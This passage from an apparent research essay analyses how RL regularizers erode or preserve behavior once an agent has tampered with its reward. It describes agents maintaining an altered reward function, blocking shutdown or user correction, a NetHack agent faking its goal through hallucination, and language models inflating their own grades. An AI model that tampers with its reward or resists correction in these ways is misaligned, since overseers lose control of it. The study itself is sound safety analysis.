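| 1,000 | 95.7% | 99.9998% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 99.98% |

The correction comes almost entirely from rare mistakes, which the policy makes about once in 22,000 samples in the two-action case. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward, a correct answer has an advantage of nearly zero and a mistake has one of nearly −1. A single mistake therefore reverses the bonus's push over the previous 22,000 samples. If the grader broke and passed everything, the failing scores would disappear and the policy would start to drift.

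Drift is more likely to make the reward vary again when answers are long. Suppose an answer is right only if every token is right, and each position has one right token and 100,000 wrong ones. Choosing the right token at one position then earns reward only if the rest of the answer is also right, so the policy has a weaker incentive to get early tokens right than late ones. With entropy in the loss and $\tau = 0.05$, the policy gets a single token right 99.98% of the time. It gets a whole answer right 97% of the time at 100 tokens and 92% at 200 tokens, but almost never at 300. Once the end of the answer becomes unreliable, the incentive to get earlier tokens right shrinks, which makes them unreliable too. Real text usually allows many right tokens at each position, so this collapse would happen at longer lengths.

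GRPO also shifts the balance, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When mistakes are rare, this makes the average correction $\sqrt{G-1}$ times as strong in groups of $G$ answers, or 2.65 times in groups of eight. With 100,000 wrong actions and $\tau = 0.1$, the policy would settle at about one mistake in 3 million answers, whereas without the division it would be right 18% of the time.

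When mistakes are very rare, Adam allows more of them than plain gradient updates do. Suppose the regularizer's gradient is 100,000 times smaller than the gradient from a batch containing a mistake. With plain updates, the effects of the two balance when one batch in 100,000 contains a mistake. With Adam at its common settings, they balance at about one in 7,900, because Adam shrinks the update from the mistake and enlarges the regularizer's steps during long stretches without mistakes.

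### The balance with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the balance depends on how often the reference policy shows the rewarded behavior. If the reference shows it with probability $q$, and the behavior earns $\delta$ more than the alternatives, the best policy shows it with probability

$$p = \frac{q\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{q\,e^{\delta/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a behavior that the reference shows 1% of the time stays at about 99.6% if it earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If everything earns the same reward, the behavior returns to 1%. Reward differences between 0 and 1 give frequencies in between.

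| Extra reward for the behavior | How often the policy shows it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 1% |

Even a full reward of 1 may not keep the policy performing a behavior that is very rare in the reference. If a trick takes three steps and the reference takes each one 1% of the time, the reference completes the trick once in a million attempts. The optimal policy completes it only 2.2% of the time with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, but over 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

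The policy can drift between two correct solutions, or between a clear explanation and a garbled one, without losing reward if the grader scores them alike. The model that surrounded a correct wind speed with gibberish had drifted in this way. If the policy drifts toward an action that earns less, the reward gradient pushes it back. Whether that push is strong enough depends on the size of the reward difference relative to $\tau$ or $\beta$ and on how many worse actions there are.

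### An agent that must maintain its fixed reward

The same calculation applies to an agent that has set its own reward to the maximum, such as the hypothetical agent that replaces its reward function through a software update. The outcome then depends on whether the reward stays high by itself.

Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes three targets for tampering: the inputs to the reward function, the function itself, and the reward signal on its way to the training algorithm. An agent that covers a camera has to keep it covered. If the training program writes a new reward into memory at every step, an agent that tampers with that value has to overwrite it at every step. But a rewritten reward function may stay in place until someone notices it.

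Suppose that in each episode the agent independently chooses whether to check on the altered function and whether to do its original task well. The reference policy checks in 1% of episodes and does the task well in 30%. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the policy ends up as follows.

| What earns the reward of 1 | Checks the function | Does the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task well | 1% | 99.99% |
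| Checking the function | 99.6% | 30% |
| Anything at all | 1% | 30% |

If the reward depends on checking, the agent loses reward whenever it fails to check, so training restores the habit. The original task no longer affects the reward, so the agent's skill at it returns to the reference level. With an entropy bonus of the same strength, the agent would check 99.995% of the time and do the task well half the time.

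This erosion is selective because training preserves any skill the agent needs to maintain its reward. An agent that must read logs and write code to protect its reward will keep those abilities. Other skills may last longer than the table suggests if they share weights with the rewarded behavior. The model that wrote gibberish on its training problem still scored well on other mathematics problems.

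D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, describes an agent whose tampering depended on many ordinary skills. The agent's task in NetHack, a dungeon game, was to stand next to a character called the oracle. It trained on the task reward plus a second reward that D'Oro's team derived from a language model's preferences. It completed the task 30% of the time without ever reaching the oracle's level. It survived for thousands of time steps until a yellow mold appeared, then killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed beside another monster until that monster looked like the oracle. A co-author explains that the agent repeatedly pressed Enter, which changed the hallucinated characters without giving the monster a turn to attack.

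If only that task reward opposed a regularizer, the agent would keep its ability to survive, recognize the mold and use hallucinations, but it could lose its skill at exploring deeper levels. D'Oro's team did not test this. They did find that a slightly reworded prompt for the language model produced an agent that went to find the real oracle.

### How quickly a lapse costs reward

Training restores maintenance only if lapses reduce the reward enough. If only one skipped check in 20 lets the altered function fail, a check is worth 0.05 on average. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that checks in 1% of episodes, the trained policy checks in 1.6% of episodes, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises this to 60%.

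Correction also depends on how soon the reward falls. If the agent skips a check and the reward falls within the same episode, the policy gradient attributes the drop to the skipped check. If the reward falls ten episodes later, a standard policy-gradient algorithm attributes the drop to the agent's actions in that later episode, so the agent can gradually stop checking and receive no correction until the function fails.

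Reward also sustains tampering more easily when honest work earns little. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that an agent prefers a tampering action that always earns 1 if honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. Tampering then earns at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more than honest work. In the KL example, the reward keeps the probability of tampering at 96.8% if honest work earns 0.2, but at only 2.7% if honest work earns 0.9.

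Africa and Ting also tested something close to a self-fixed reward. They had the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer a question and then grade their own answers between 0 and 1. In one setup, this grade was the reward. When Llama wrote one-sentence news summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, accuracy reached about 0.20.

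To keep their reward, these models only had to write a high grade every time, and the reward kept reinforcing this. The runs don't show erosion by regularizers, though. Africa and Ting list no entropy bonus or KL penalty, and at their settings weight decay would shrink the adapter by only about 0.02% over 500 rounds. Llama's low accuracy more likely reflects the lack of any reward for better summaries. Because the update also covered the answer, a high grade may have reinforced whatever summary came before it.

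Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on single-digit arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward. But in this setup the grade was the whole reward, so correct arithmetic added nothing directly. Mistral may have kept the skill because nothing in the training pushed strongly against it.

### A reward that stays high whatever happens

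If the altered reward function is secure and gives the same total reward whatever the agent does, nothing opposes the drift, and the policy moves toward the point where its regularizers alone would take it. The agent loses its original skills and the ability that let it tamper with the reward function, unless the reference policy already had that ability.

If the agent instead receives the maximum at every step, longer episodes still pay more, so training could reinforce blocking a shutdown.

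### If the channel fails after the policy has drifted

An engineer may repair the reward function, or the alteration may fail on its own. If the failure leaves the reward at zero for every action, the reward is still constant and the drift continues.

If the original reward returns, learning restarts from the drifted policy. In the KL example, the agent would do its task well in 30% of episodes. About 94% of groups of eight would then contain both good and bad attempts, so relearning could begin at once. Under an entropy bonus with one right action and 100,000 wrong ones, a fully drifted policy would choose the right one once in 100,001 attempts, so only about one group of eight in 12,500 would contain a correct answer. It might not recover in a practical training run, even though the repaired reward is perfectly informative.

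The agent could also tamper again. If the drifted policy tampers in 1% of episodes, and one successful attempt alters the reward for every later episode, the chance of this happening within 100 episodes is 63%. Learning would stop again, perhaps before the agent had recovered its skill at the task. An engineer who repairs the reward function would therefore also need to block the tampering or return to a saved copy of the policy from before the drift.

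### Whether such an agent freezes or goes idle

A policy-gradient agent keeps acting even when its reward is fixed at the maximum, because its weights determine the probability of every action whether or not there is more reward to gain. If the weights are frozen, it behaves as it did before the reward changed.

Turner makes the related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward in policy-gradient methods changes how an agent makes decisions but does not automatically become its goal. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button when it puts trash in a can. The robot may understand that the button changes how it will behave, but the training has reinforced decisions about trash, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. If someone fixed the reward at its maximum and stopped training, a robot like this would still collect trash.

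Turner describes how reward strengthens a behavior, but continued training with regularizers can also weaken it. Once collecting trash earns no more reward than ignoring it, a KL penalty returns the behavior to its frequency in the reference policy. The robot may therefore stop collecting trash, but this takes many updates and doesn't happen because the robot is satisfied with having reached the maximum reward.

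A reply to Turner's essay argues that a policy that understands the world and chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. This is a serious objection to Turner's forecast of what training produces, but the selection depends on differences in reward. Once the reward is pinned, seeking reward has no advantage over any other habit, and the regularizers can erode it too. However, if the agent needs to reason about reward to maintain the reward channel, training preserves that reasoning.

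Gao, in *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, distinguishes the training algorithm from the policy it selects. He argues that a sufficiently powerful algorithm would tend to find policies that tamper, whether or not they care about reward as such, but that training would not select a policy that cares about a memory register not connected to the algorithm. This supports the prediction that the policy will keep maintaining a live channel, since training keeps selecting for it. It doesn't imply that the agent will become inactive afterward.

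Planning agents, by contrast, choose actions by comparing expected future rewards, so they can change their behavior as soon as the reward function changes, without any weight updates. If every action is certain to lead to the same total reward, such an agent's behavior depends on how it breaks ties. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an idealized planner that breaks ties by a fixed order. An agent like that could repeat one action forever, which would look like freezing, while a different tie-breaking rule could keep it switching between actions.

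Ring and Orseau give their planner a delusion box, which lets it rewrite its own observations, including the reward. They show that a reward-maximizing planner will use the box by the time its estimated probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold rises with $\bar r$, from 67% at an expected reward of 0.5 to 95% at 0.95.

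Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program, so the agent can lose its ability to keep the reward at 1. In a special case with only two possible programs, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, the optimal reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose sole goal is to preserve its own program. Such an agent would act if something threatened its program. It might still avoid exploring, since they also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments.

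*Universal agents and utility functions* discusses the Simpleton Gambit, a bargain that offers an agent maximal utility if it lets itself be changed into a simpleton. The change to its program would make the agent idle, which a constant reward alone would not do.

In a grid world studied by Everitt and colleagues, the agent's reward still depends on its actions after it tampers with the reward function. The function gives +1 or −1 for each diamond and each rock in a goal area, and the agent can change these values by walking over certain tiles. An optimal reward-maximizing agent sets both values to +1, which makes reward easier to earn, and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

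They note one exception to the incentive to tamper. An agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. But if a user might correct that function later, an agent that plans to maximize the reward it will actually observe has a reason to prevent the correction, and they count blocking it as tampering too.

Everitt and colleagues also study planners that score the future with their current reward function, even if they expect someone to change it. Under certain assumptions, such an agent, if it anticipates its own later behavior, can only have an incentive to preserve the function, in the sense of ensuring that whatever is optimal under a later function is also optimal under the current one. If the current function is constant, every behavior is optimal under it, so any later function meets this condition and the agent has no reason to guard its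 constant reward. Two planners that both have their reward at the maximum can therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on which reward function they use to score the future.

| Agent | Reward stays high whatever it does | Reward stays high only with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Acts as before | Acts as before, and nothing corrects its lapses |
| In training, no regularizers | Keeps its policy, apart from noise | Training reinforces maintenance |
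| In training, with regularizers | Drifts to the regularizers' endpoint | Keeps what maintenance needs and loses other skills |
| Planner that maximizes future observed reward | Breaks ties among all actions | Guards the reward and its own ability to do so |

The table assumes that training corrects lapses quickly enough and that the reward difference is large compared with the coefficients.

A comment on Gao's post says that a policy that tampers and then disconnects the training algorithm is equivalent, under selection, to one that tampers and leaves it connected. Both have earned the same reward by that point. But if the algorithm includes regularizers, only the policy that leaves it connected keeps changing.

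An agent that tampers with its reward to protect its values would have to account for this drift. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control over the reward button to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Holding the reward constant would stop the reward from changing those values, but it would also leave nothing to oppose the regularizers. To keep its values, the agent would have to stop the weight updates or give itself a higher reward for acting on those values than for anything else.
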